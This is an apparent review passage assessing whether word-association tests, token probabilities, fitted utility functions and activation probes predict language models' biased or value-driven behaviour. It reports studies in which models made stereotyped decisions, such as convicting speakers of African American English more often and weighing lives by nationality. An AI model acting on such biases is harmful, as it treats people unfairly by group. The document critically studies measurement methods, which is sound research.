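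To check, they trained embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and built two kinds of application on them. The first was a coreference system, which works out whom a pronoun refers to. It is biased if it handles "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" better than the same sentence with "she". The second was a hate speech detector, which is biased if it works better for messages aimed at one group than for those aimed at another. The team then raised or lowered the bias in each embedding by removing some sentences from the training text or by adjusting the finished vectors, for example moving "she" and "housekeeper" further apart. After each change, they ran WEAT again and measured the bias of the application.

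Across hundreds of trained models, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no relationship between WEAT and bias in applications that held in every setting. In coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias for word2vec and none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, they found no overall relationship. The correlation with one measure of bias was positive when they had adjusted the vectors and negative when they had changed the training text. In Spanish, WEAT had no positive correlation with gender bias under any condition. They advised engineers to stop relying on WEAT and to test applications directly.

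### Matching the words

The coreference task gave the clearest relationship, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought this was because both it and WEAT used words about careers. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, thought that even these two were poorly matched. One of the WEAT lists, for example, measures whether an embedding associates boys with mathematics and girls with the arts, while the coreference sentences depend on whether it associates men with being doctors and women with being secretaries. An embedding could have one of these gender stereotypes without the other.

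Katô and Miyao therefore took their word lists from the applications' own test data. For coreference, they used the occupations in the test sentences and compared "he" and "him" with "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words that were unusually common in hateful messages, or in messages about one group. They then repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings.

The rank correlation between WEAT and bias in coreference was between .83 and .91 with the matched lists and between −.22 and .11 with the standard lists. For hate speech the matched lists made little difference, and the correlations ranged from −.23 to .33. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word does not make a message hateful, so a detector has to consider more than which words go together. When a pronoun is ambiguous, a coreference system does something much closer to what WEAT measures, since it links an occupation to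 "he" or "she".

This closely resembles the correspondence principle from research on people. Matching the words was enough for coreference because the task was already nearly the same, but not for hate speech, where the task differed. The effect is far larger than in the human data, where a close match improved the IAT's predictions only slightly, if at all.

But part of the contrast comes from the design of the experiment. Katô and Miyao also used expanded versions of the matched lists to raise and lower the bias in the embeddings. This moved occupations towards or away from "he" and "she", which is exactly what both measures measure. The correlation of .9 therefore shows that both respond to the same intervention, but not that WEAT could pick out the less biased of two unaltered embeddings. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero produced a noticeable gap in coreference performance.

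### Asking a chatbot to pair words

WEAT needs access to the vectors, which companies often keep private, and it does not capture how later training changes a model's answers. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the vectors with a prompt and studied models that had looked nearly unbiased on direct tests. GPT-4, for instance, had correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of questions that invited a stereotyped guess.

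In their word-association test, the model might have to divide a shuffled list of home words and office words between Julia and Ben. The score is:

bias = (home words given to Julia ÷ all words given to Julia) + (office words given to Ben ÷ all words given to Ben) − 1

Suppose there are seven home words and seven office words. If Julia gets five home words and two office words, and Ben gets the rest, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A perfectly stereotyped split scores 1, an even split scores 0, and a perfectly reversed one scores −1. One example in the paper does not follow this formula. Julia gets three of the seven home words and Ben gets six of the seven office words, which the paper scores as 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. But Julia has four words in total and Ben has ten, so the formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35.

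Bai and colleagues gave the test to eight models, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant bias in 19 of them. Some scores were extreme. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". People's IAT results are never this extreme, since even a strong result is a difference of a fraction of a second. Such a list might reflect the model's own leaning or its knowledge of a stereotype, but the score could be a useful predictor either way.

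To test whether word associations predict decisions, the team wrote a decision task for each stereotype. For gender and careers, the model first writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple. It then recommends which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. For race, it might recommend which of two preschoolers should draw "painful" and which should draw "joyful". Averaged over all eight models, the decisions also followed the stereotypes more often than chance.

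The main evidence that associations predict decisions comes from 617 prompts to GPT-4. Bai and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a stereotyped decision from the association score. The coefficient was b = 0.986, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.753 to 1.219. Each extra point on the score therefore multiplies the odds by e^0.986, or about 2.68. The main paper describes this as an increase in the "chance" of a discriminatory decision, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of chances. With the intercept of 0.457 from the supplement, the model's predictions are:

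score 0: odds = e^0.457 = 1.58, so the chance is 61%

score 1: odds = e^(0.457 + 0.986) = 4.23, so the chance is 81%

When a model's word associations go from evenly split to perfectly stereotyped, the chance of a stereotyped decision rises by 20 percentage points. The correlation between score and decision is .35, more than three times the average of .10 in the largest meta-analysis of human studies.

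### How much of the link could the design create?

The two correlations are not comparable, partly because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt. It paired the words, wrote the profiles, and then made the decision. Bai and colleagues wanted to match each association score with a decision from the same "individual", as psychologists do when they test one person twice. But a language model generates each word from all of the text before it. When GPT-4 recommended someone for the wedding workshop, that text included its own list of word pairs, perhaps with "wedding – Julia" in it.

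That could produce a correlation without any lasting association. Suppose GPT-4 had no leaning and split the words at random, but tended to stay consistent with what it had already written. In some runs it would give Julia most of the home words, then write a profile and make a decision to match. In others it would give her the office words and then the management workshop. The score would predict the decision well within each prompt, but it wouldn't predict what the model would do in a new conversation.

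The regression also pools all 21 stereotypes without a term for the topic. If both tasks bring out stronger stereotypes about careers than about Buddhism, the score will predict the decision even if the two are unrelated within each topic. Consistent with this, the correlation was higher, at .65, when the team averaged the prompts for each topic. A correlation across topics would still show which topics to worry about, but not that a higher score on a given topic makes a biased decision on that topic more likely.

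Bai and colleagues also ran the association and decision tests separately, rather than in combined prompts, and their supplement lists GPT-4's average on each of the 21 topics. The averages from the first version of the association test and from a version of the decision test that used synonyms of the original words have a correlation of about .03. The comparison is rough because 21 topics leave a wide margin of error and other versions of the decision test gave somewhat different results, but the correlation is still far below .65.

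Some of the mismatches are large. GPT-4 scored 0.997 for associating disabled people with unpleasant words, almost the maximum, yet made the stereotyped choice in only 40% of the decisions about disability. Its association score for surnames common among Black Americans was almost zero, but it made the stereotyped choice about Black job applicants 80% of the time. The correspondence principle may explain the second case. The association test paired the surnames with words such as "love" and "awful", while the decision was about who should apply for a lower-status job.

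Bai and colleagues also repeated the analysis with GPT-4 set to pick the most probable next word every time, which removes most of the random variation between runs. The link between word associations and decisions became stronger (b = 2.21). So the link probably isn't explained entirely by the model assigning words at random and then making decisions that match, although the supplement leaves it unclear whether the two tasks still shared a prompt here. A more direct check would be to give the model a word list with the names already filled in at random and see whether its decisions follow the list. If they do, the text in the prompt is driving the decision. In principle, the shared prompt could account for the entire link, and how much would remain without it cannot be determined from the published results.

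Bai and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that their decision task "mirrors the word association test". Assigning Julia and Ben to "wedding" and "management" is almost another round of word pairing. The task also forces the model to compare two people. When the team described only one person and asked GPT-4 for a yes or no, the bias shrank. GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science. The standard IAT also predicts comparisons best. This limit matters in practice because a user who asks a language model whether one applicant suits one job isn't asking for the kind of choice that the test predicts.

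### Does a higher-scoring model behave differently?

The regression compares prompts within one model, so it cannot show that models with higher association scores make more biased decisions than models with lower ones. Human studies of the IAT compare people in this way, and inferring the values of a particular AI system requires the same comparison between models. Among the eight models that Bai and colleagues tested, larger ones tended to have higher association scores, but their decisions were no more biased.

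Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared 24 models on altruism, which is closer to what most people mean by a value than a group stereotype is. Each model sorted words such as "generous", "caring", "greedy" and "cruel" into "self-interest" or "other-interest". Scores run from −1 to 1 and are positive when a model assigns pleasant words to other-interest and unpleasant ones to self-interest. The models then made 17 choices, three times each, between an option that benefits oneself and one that benefits others. One choice was whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. The models also rated their own altruism on a 15-item questionnaire.

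The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time on average, ranging from 48% to 85%. The correlation between association score and behaviour was .22, with a 95% confidence interval from −.19 to .57. Andric concludes that implicit associations "do not predict behavior", but the interval is too wide to support so firm a conclusion. The true correlation could be slightly negative, meaning that models with more altruistic associations behave less altruistically, or it could be higher than the IAT's average in any of the three major meta-analyses. All three averages fall well within the interval.

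With 24 models, the study had a 71% chance of detecting a correlation of .50 and a much smaller chance of detecting one of .22. A researcher would need about 160 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .22. There may not be that many worth testing, and models from the same company share so much training that they are hardly independent. Andric's pilot with eight models had found a correlation of −.63, which shows how unreliable estimates from so few models can be.

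The scores were also bunched near the maximum, so even a strong relationship will look weak. They averaged 0.87, and 42% of the models scored above 0.9. Grok-4-fast scored 0.99 and chose the altruistic option 56% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and chose it 85% of the time. A larger sample would not solve this bunching, because it comes from the words used in the test. "Selfish" means putting one's own interests first, so a model that matches it with "self-interest" has shown only that it knows what the word means. Andric concedes that the task measures explicit semantic associations rather than unconscious attitudes.

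The measure of behaviour also has problems. To stop the models from hedging, the prompts told them that they were advising a friend, so the answers show what sacrifices a model recommends to other people. One scenario asks whether to wait for help or swim out to a drowning stranger, and swimming out, the altruistic answer, may be bad advice. Self-report correlated with the answers slightly more strongly than the association test did, at .36, but its confidence interval also included zero. The study therefore doesn't establish whether either measure predicts altruistic choices, or which predicts them better.

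### Medical decisions

In the largest follow-up to the work of Bai and colleagues, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models word-association tests on 24 medical topics. On one topic, ChatGPT-4o scored 0.997 for linking White patients with words such as "compliant" and Black patients with words such as "non-compliant". In the matching decision task, the model writes profiles of a White and a Black patient, then picks which is more likely to be "adherent" and which "resistant". About 66% of all decisions followed the stereotype.

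Jia and colleagues avoided the main weakness of the earlier study by running every trial in a fresh session, so a model making a decision could not see its earlier word list. They then used logistic regression to test whether the association score predicted the decision. According to the abstract, stronger associations "significantly predicted discriminatory choices".

The results in the body of the paper show the opposite. The reported odds ratios include 0.055 for gender, 0.087 for health care systems and 0.166 for race. An odds ratio below 1 means that higher association scores went with fewer stereotyped decisions. A ratio of 0.055 would be an enormous effect, with each extra point on the score cutting the odds of a stereotyped decision to about an eighteenth. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the inverse relationship and suggest that blatant bias triggers a model's safety training, while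 subtler bias gets past it. A simpler possibility is that they coded one variable backwards, in which case the true odds ratios for these three categories would be between about 6 and 18. Until someone reanalyses the data, the regression is not good evidence in either direction.

The category averages, which do not depend on the regression, suggest that association scores predict decisions poorly. Socioeconomic status had the second-highest association score, at 0.56, but the least biased decisions, with about 56% following the stereotype. Religion had a low association score of 0.18 but the most biased decisions, at about 70%. On health insurance, the association score was 1, the maximum, yet ChatGPT-4o's decisions leaned slightly against the stereotype. Someone using the association test to decide which kinds of patient needed protection would have focused on insurance and overlooked religion.

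*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) extends the method to transgender people. It tests whether models pair negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", and also has them allocate health care appointments. The allocation task is a tougher test of whether associations predict decisions, because it resembles word pairing less than choosing who is "adherent" does.

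### Bedtime stories and other realistic tasks

All of these decisions are artificial, since few people ask a chatbot questions like which of two preschoolers should draw "painful". In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared short bias tests with requests that people do make. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, and looked only at gender and occupation.

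One short test used the sentences about physicians and secretaries from the coreference studies. Another gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared how likely male and female words were to come next. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, descriptions of imaginary product users, and short exercises for people learning English. The researchers counted the pronouns to see whether each text was about a man or a woman. All the tests and tasks used the same 40 occupations and the same three measures of bias: how far the model was from an even split between men and women, how much it favoured men overall, and how closely it followed the stereotype for each job.

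The short tests were no better than chance at identifying the least biased model. Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one looked least biased on all three measures, but it was least biased in only two of the nine comparisons from the realistic tasks. A random pick would be right in three on average.

With only seven models, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, and neither short test has a model pair words with groups. But the study casts doubt on the most encouraging result from the embedding research. One of its short tests uses the coreference sentences that WEAT predicted so well with matched lists, and models that did well on them did not reliably write less stereotyped stories, even though both kinds of test used the same occupations and measures of bias. So matching the subject matter does not seem to be enough when the tasks are quite different.

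Results were also inconsistent across the realistic tasks. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might write lopsided language exercises. A lasting tendency to associate certain jobs with men should appear to some degree in all three kinds of writing, and a good test could detect it. But if each task has its own pattern, there may be no general bias for any test to measure. Lum and colleagues conclude that each use needs its own evaluation.

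Bai and colleagues recommend their test only as a first indicator of where to look, because nobody can list every decision that a model might get wrong. That is a sensible use for a test that is easy to run, but the evidence so far suggests it would be unreliable. The test flagged disability and health insurance, where the decisions were not noticeably biased, and missed the biased decisions about religion and Black job applicants.

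Direct tests of decisions are also much easier to run on AI systems than on people. Psychologists turned to indirect measures partly because they can rarely watch the same manager judge the same applicant twice, once as a White man and once as a Black man. With a language model, that comparison takes two prompts. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a 2025 study that gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected 1.7 million recommendations. The models sometimes changed the urgency, the tests or the treatment when only the patient's background differed. An association test would have to add to such evidence, most plausibly by predicting decisions nobody has thought to test, and no published study has yet shown that it can.

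## Do token probabilities show what a language model would say or choose?

Token probabilities show how close a model came to writing something else, which a word-association test cannot show because it scores finished text. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, a researcher who asks once will probably see "yes" and miss the 30% chance of "no". When an answer is a single token, its probability is the rate at which the model will give that answer to that prompt, provided the software samples tokens at the probabilities the model computes. Response times have no such direct connection to behaviour. Difficulties arise when the answer is longer than one token, or when the researcher wants to know about more than the reply to one prompt.

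### From probabilities to a score

To score a sentence, researchers multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. The product is tiny, so they add logarithms instead. Suppose a sentence has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Its score is:

ln 0.1 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.5 = −2.30 − 1.61 − 0.69 = −4.60

A fourth token with a probability of 0.5 would lower the score to −5.30, because every extra token makes a sentence less probable. Some researchers correct for this by dividing the score by the number of tokens, which gives −1.53 for the short version and −1.32 for the long one, so the long version now scores higher. If the two sentences expressed opposite opinions, the choice of correction would determine which opinion the model seemed to favour.

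Comparing sentences that differ as little as possible is safer. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Both contain the same words, so neither length nor word rarity can explain a difference in score. Opinions can rarely be paired this way. "Lying to a friend is wrong" and "Lying to a friend is fine" differ by one word, but "wrong" and "fine" are not equally common in text, for reasons unrelated to lying.

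A forced choice avoids the problem of length. The researcher labels two options A and B, reads the probability of each letter as the first token of the reply, ignores every other token, and rescales the two probabilities to add to 1. The method works if the model is about to answer with one of the two letters.

### When the letter and the written answer disagree

Suppose a prompt asks whether a city should spend spare money on (A) parks or (B) police, and the model's first-token probabilities are 0.90 for "I", 0.03 for "B", 0.01 for "A", and 0.06 for everything else. Rescaling the probabilities of "A" and "B" to sum to 1 gives B a score of 0.03 ÷ 0.04 = 75%. But the model will most likely start with "I", and may go on to write "I would choose A". The 75% applies only to replies that start with "A" or "B", which together have a 4% chance.

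*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave six models 414 survey questions about public issues and compared the highest-scoring first token with the option chosen in the written answer. The two disagreed on as many as 66.2% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model and as few as 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explain part of the gap, since the smallest model declined to answer about half of the questions. A sample answer in the prompt could also distort the first-token scores. When the sample was "C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on general knowledge, found disagreement rates between 10.2% and 56.8%, although the prompt had asked for a single letter.

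Later models still have this problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, checked whether the most probable first token was an answer letter. On a standard test of general knowledge, it was a letter for only 9.5% of questions with Llama 3.1 8B and 10.7% with Phi-4, but 85.9% with Qwen 2 7B. Even when the first token is a letter, it may not be the model's answer, since "A" may be the start of "A possible answer could be C".

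One proposed remedy is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply, such as "my answer is:", and reading the next token. This raised the share of answer letters to 99.3% for Llama 3.1 but only 41.2% for Phi-4. Prefilling suits a test of knowledge, but in a test of values it can draw an opinion from a model that would otherwise have refused to give one. The refusal may be what users would see.

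*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, and allowed only the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost exactly 1, because it was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers together had a probability of about 0.000000000005, but rescaling them to sum to 1 produced what looked like an ordinary forecast.

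Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating questions that the reader got right from those it got wrong. Their average AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.49, and guessing gives 0.5. Prefilling raised the average AUC to 0.62. On nine open models, the permitted answers typically had less than half of the probability before prefilling and more than half afterwards.

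A score can still be useful when the total is tiny. In another test, Guo and colleagues checked whether a model's probability for "True" could identify its correct answers to trivia questions. "True" and "False" together typically had a probability below one in ten million, yet comparing their probabilities gave an AUC of 0.86. Only a comparison with the outcome of interest could show which of the two tests' scores was informative.

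Researchers cannot check many of the best-known models in this way. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, reports that OpenAI provided probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but that none were available for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it tested. Reasoning models also write at length before they answer, so their first token is rarely the answer. The first token may also have little bearing on the final answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems, but it solved nearly as many when the researchers forced it to start with a token it almost never used.

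### Predicting text, choosing an answer and reporting a belief

Even when the model answers with one token, the meaning of that token's probability depends on what the model is doing. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues a story about the coin should write "heads" as often as people do in such stories, which may be more or less than 60%. A model asked to guess the next toss should give "heads" a probability of 1, because always guessing heads is right most often. A model asked how likely heads is should write "60%". All three models could have the same correct belief about the coin.

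A chatbot is trained both to predict text and to choose answers, so its probabilities reflect a mixture of the two. Wagner and Abend argue that this explains the common finding that models are overconfident. Researchers find that models give answers a higher probability than the rate at which those answers are correct, but a model trained to give its best guess should put most of its probability on that guess.

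Wagner and Abend's argument concerns beliefs about events, but it applies at least as well to values. If a model gives option A a probability of 0.99, it may favour A strongly, or it may favour A very slightly and always choose whatever it favours. We cannot tell which from the probability. Wagner and Abend propose having the model state its probabilities in words, though they concede that such statements are often inaccurate. For values, this means relying on self-report, and researchers turned to indirect tests to avoid that.

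### What the probabilities measure well

Log-probabilities do work well for some purposes. Kauf and colleagues tested three models with 7 billion parameters, each before and after training to follow instructions. Log-probabilities favoured the plausible sentence in 93–97% of pairs in which the alternative was impossible, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", and in 71–82% of pairs with milder contrasts, such as the nanny and the boy. Direct questions about plausibility were much less reliable, and two of the three models did no better than chance with any wording. The instruction-trained version of the third, Mistral, judged 84% of the nanny-type pairs correctly with one wording and 50% with another, compared with 73% for its log-probabilities. A well-worded question could therefore beat log-probabilities, but nobody would have known in advance which wording to use.

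Token probabilities succeed here because nannies tutor boys more often than boys tutor nannies, in life and in text, so a model that learns to predict text also learns which is more plausible. There is no similar reason to expect a model to assign high probabilities to the views it acts on. A view may get a high probability only because many sentences in the training text express it.

Probabilities also reveal leanings that are hard to see in a few answers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) computed the probability of every permitted answer when a model picks a number, instead of asking repeatedly and counting the answers. The probabilities showed that the models' uneven choices came almost entirely from the models themselves rather than from the software that samples their tokens. They also gave the chance that a model would reply with a valid number at all, which was as low as 21% in the conditions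 the paper kept.

However, a model can lean towards one word and still often produce another. Suppose a model completes a sentence about someone whose pronoun is "she" with probabilities of 0.6 for "she" and 0.4 for "he". A test that takes the most probable word will record no error, but a test that samples sentences will find that about 40% of them misgender the person. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) analyses this disagreement mathematically for tests of misgendering. The lower the top word's probability, the more often the two kinds of test must disagree. Recording the full 60–40 split would avoid this problem.

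### Dialect prejudice and matched guises

In a matched-guise test, listeners rate recordings of what they take to be different speakers, but some of the voices belong to one person using two languages or dialects. Wallace Lambert and colleagues used the method in Montreal around 1960 to study attitudes towards speakers of French and English. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it for language models. They presented texts in African American English and in Standard American English, and compared the probabilities of adjectives describing the speaker. For "lazy", the score is:

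ln [P("lazy" after the African American English text) ÷ P("lazy" after the Standard American English text)]

If the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.001, the score is ln 2 = 0.69. Both probabilities are for "lazy", so how common the word is in general doesn't affect the score. This solves the problem with "wrong" and "fine". The models associated African American English with less favourable adjectives, although the newer ones produced mostly favourable adjectives when the prompt explicitly mentioned Black people.

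Hofmann and colleagues then checked whether the prejudice extended to decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of those who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

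This is a stronger check, because these verdicts resemble adjectives much less than Bai and colleagues' decisions resembled their word pairings. But Hofmann and colleagues also read the decisions from token probabilities, comparing words such as "convicted" and "acquitted". Some of the agreement could therefore come from using the same method for both measures, and a chatbot that wrote out its reasoning might reach different verdicts. The results also show only that dialect affects both adjectives and decisions on average, not that a model with more prejudiced adjective scores makes harsher decisions than other models.

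### Two ways to mistake familiarity for liking

Response times and token probabilities are easy to record, but they are not themselves attitudes. Researchers need a theory to connect speed on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) with association, and familiarity with the names used in the test can make responses just as fast.

A high token probability, like a fast response, can mean that something was expected, whether or not anyone likes it. To measure how predictable a word is, psychologists who study reading ask people to complete a sentence and count how many supply that word. People usually read predictable words faster, and language models tend to give them higher probabilities.

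Token probabilities are an imperfect measure even of what people expect. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared the Pythia family of models with human completions of 3,085 sentences. The best model's probabilities correlated at .49 with the human figures. Words that three-quarters of people had supplied got a probability of only about 0.25. A researcher who wants to infer values from these probabilities also needs a theory of why a model that favours an outcome would assign higher probabilities to certain words, and has to test that theory against other explanations.

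### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to infer models' values from a pattern across thousands of choices rather than from single ones. They wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and presented them in pairs to 23 models with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They generally ran each prompt ten times and presented the options in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent. Repeated answers estimate the same quantity as a first-token probability, and researchers can collect them even from models whose probabilities are private.

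The number of queries grows quickly as more items are compared. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, which took 102,960 queries. Mazeika and colleagues had 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a program to choose the most informative ones.

They then fitted a model of choice that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the language model chooses x over y is:

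P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)]

Φ converts a distance on a standard bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1.2 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.32, the distance is (1.2 − 0.4) ÷ √(0.32 + 0.32) = 1, and the model is predicted to choose x 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Like the D score, the formula divides a difference between averages by a measure of variability. A large gap in utility can therefore mean a strong preference or just a consistent one. Wagner and Abend's problem applies here too, since a model that reliably picks the slightly better option will appear to strongly prefer it.

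Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest models produced cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak, in less than 1% of the sampled triples. Coherence alone is weak evidence of values, because any stable rule produces it. A model that always chose the outcome that came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and the fitted utilities would predict its choices perfectly. But two other findings show that the models' rankings depend on what the outcomes mean. GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar in seven languages, although translation changes alphabetical order. The larger models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average of its possible outcomes.

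The most widely quoted results were exchange rates. GPT-4o seemed willing to give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (difference in b)/a. Suppose b differs by 0.23. With a slope of 1, the rate is e^0.23 = 1.26, so a life in one country counts for about a quarter more than a life in the other. With a slope of 0.1, the rate is e^2.3, or about 10. The preference between countries is the same, but with the smaller slope the model hardly responds to the number of lives. An extreme exchange rate may therefore mean that a model neglects quantities, which is also worrying but is different from strongly favoring one country.

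### Do the fitted preferences predict anything else?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but the researchers were still asking for a preference, only without lettered options.

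Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a harder test. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which ranked either high or low in that model's own utilities. A panel of language models compared the entries without being shown the promised outcome.

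Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons with work done for an outcome the model ranked low (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so it was no better. The test could detect differences in quality, because telling the models how important it was to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, and promising to fund something harmful reduced the win rate to 40.5% against a prompt with no sponsor.

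The fitted preferences may still be meaningful. A conscientious translator might do equally good work for a charity she likes and one she doesn't, and the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. But Zhou and Ackerman's result counts against treating a coherent ranking as a set of goals that the model will work towards whenever it can. They also describe a related study by Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advice about where to donate is close to the question that produced the ranking.

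## Do values read from a model's activations guide its behaviour?

Word pairings and token probabilities are both outputs of a language model, and companies have trained models to give acceptable answers. A probe uses activations, the numbers that the model computes before it produces an output. If training changed what a model writes but not what it favours, its activations might still show what it favours. Training a probe requires access to a model's internals, so researchers mostly study open models, many of them small.

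### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a text involves honesty. The researcher collects 1,000 short texts, labels each one 1 if it involves honesty and 0 if it doesn't, and runs them all through the model. The model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces several thousand activations for every token. The researcher picks one layer and saves the activations at the last token, or their average over all tokens. A program then searches for weights that give honesty texts high scores and other texts low ones:

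score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Many probes convert the score into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score), so a score of 2 becomes an 88% probability that the text involves honesty. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on texts held back from training.

A probe's accuracy on those texts means little unless it beats the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If 90 of 100 test texts involve honesty, a program that always answers "honesty" is right 90% of the time without using any activations.

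Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave language models scenarios with two defensible options. On one scale the options differed in obedience versus emancipation, and on the other in sacred versus secular values. The team then trained probes on four open models to predict which option the model itself chose, with 60 scenarios per scale. Accuracies ranged from 68.3% to 96.7%, against majority-class rates of 51.7% to 90.0%. Four of the eight results show why both figures matter:

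| Model and scale | Probe accuracy | Majority-class rate | Extra scenarios right, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, obedient–emancipative | 96.7% | 90.0% | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, sacred–secular | 93.3% | 63.3% | 18 |
| Qwen3 8B, obedient–emancipative | 68.3% | 51.7% | 10 |
| T-lite, sacred–secular | 93.3% | 53.3% | 24 |

The most accurate probe had the smallest margin, because Gemma chose the same kind of option in 54 of the 60 scenarios. All these margins are probably a little too high. Didenko and colleagues tried every layer and reported the best one without checking that choice on new scenarios, and the best of about 40 noisy results usually looks better than it is.

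### Decoding, using and favouring

A successful probe shows that researchers can decode information from a model's activations. It does not show that the model uses the information or favours the value it concerns. A restaurant critic can taste how salty a soup is and take that into account in a review without liking salt. Similarly, a model needs some representation of cruelty to summarise a war novel, and may use that representation to answer questions about the plot, but neither fact suggests that it favours cruelty. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026), a study of models navigating small mazes, treats the accuracy of its probes as evidence of decoding only.

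Even decoding is harder to establish than high accuracy suggests. When there are more activations than training texts, a program can almost always find weights that sort those texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. For example, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, fitting 2,049 adjustable numbers per probe to 64 training texts.

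Testing on held-out texts helps, but a powerful probe can still learn the task by itself instead of finding a distinction the model already makes. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The same words recur in the test texts, so a probe that can memorise each word's label will score well. If a probe gets 95% on the real task and 92% on the control task, most of its success may come from memorising. If it gets only 60% on the control task, the activations probably make the real distinction easy to find. This is one reason researchers favour linear probes, which have less capacity to learn a complicated task.

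A control task cannot detect a probe that has learned a superficial cue, such as the word "honest" itself. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of simpler components called features. Most of the features found to separate moral prompts from neutral ones responded to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt, and much less to what the prompt was about. Testing a probe on a new dataset with different wording and format is a better check for such cues.

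### Probes for values and ethical frameworks

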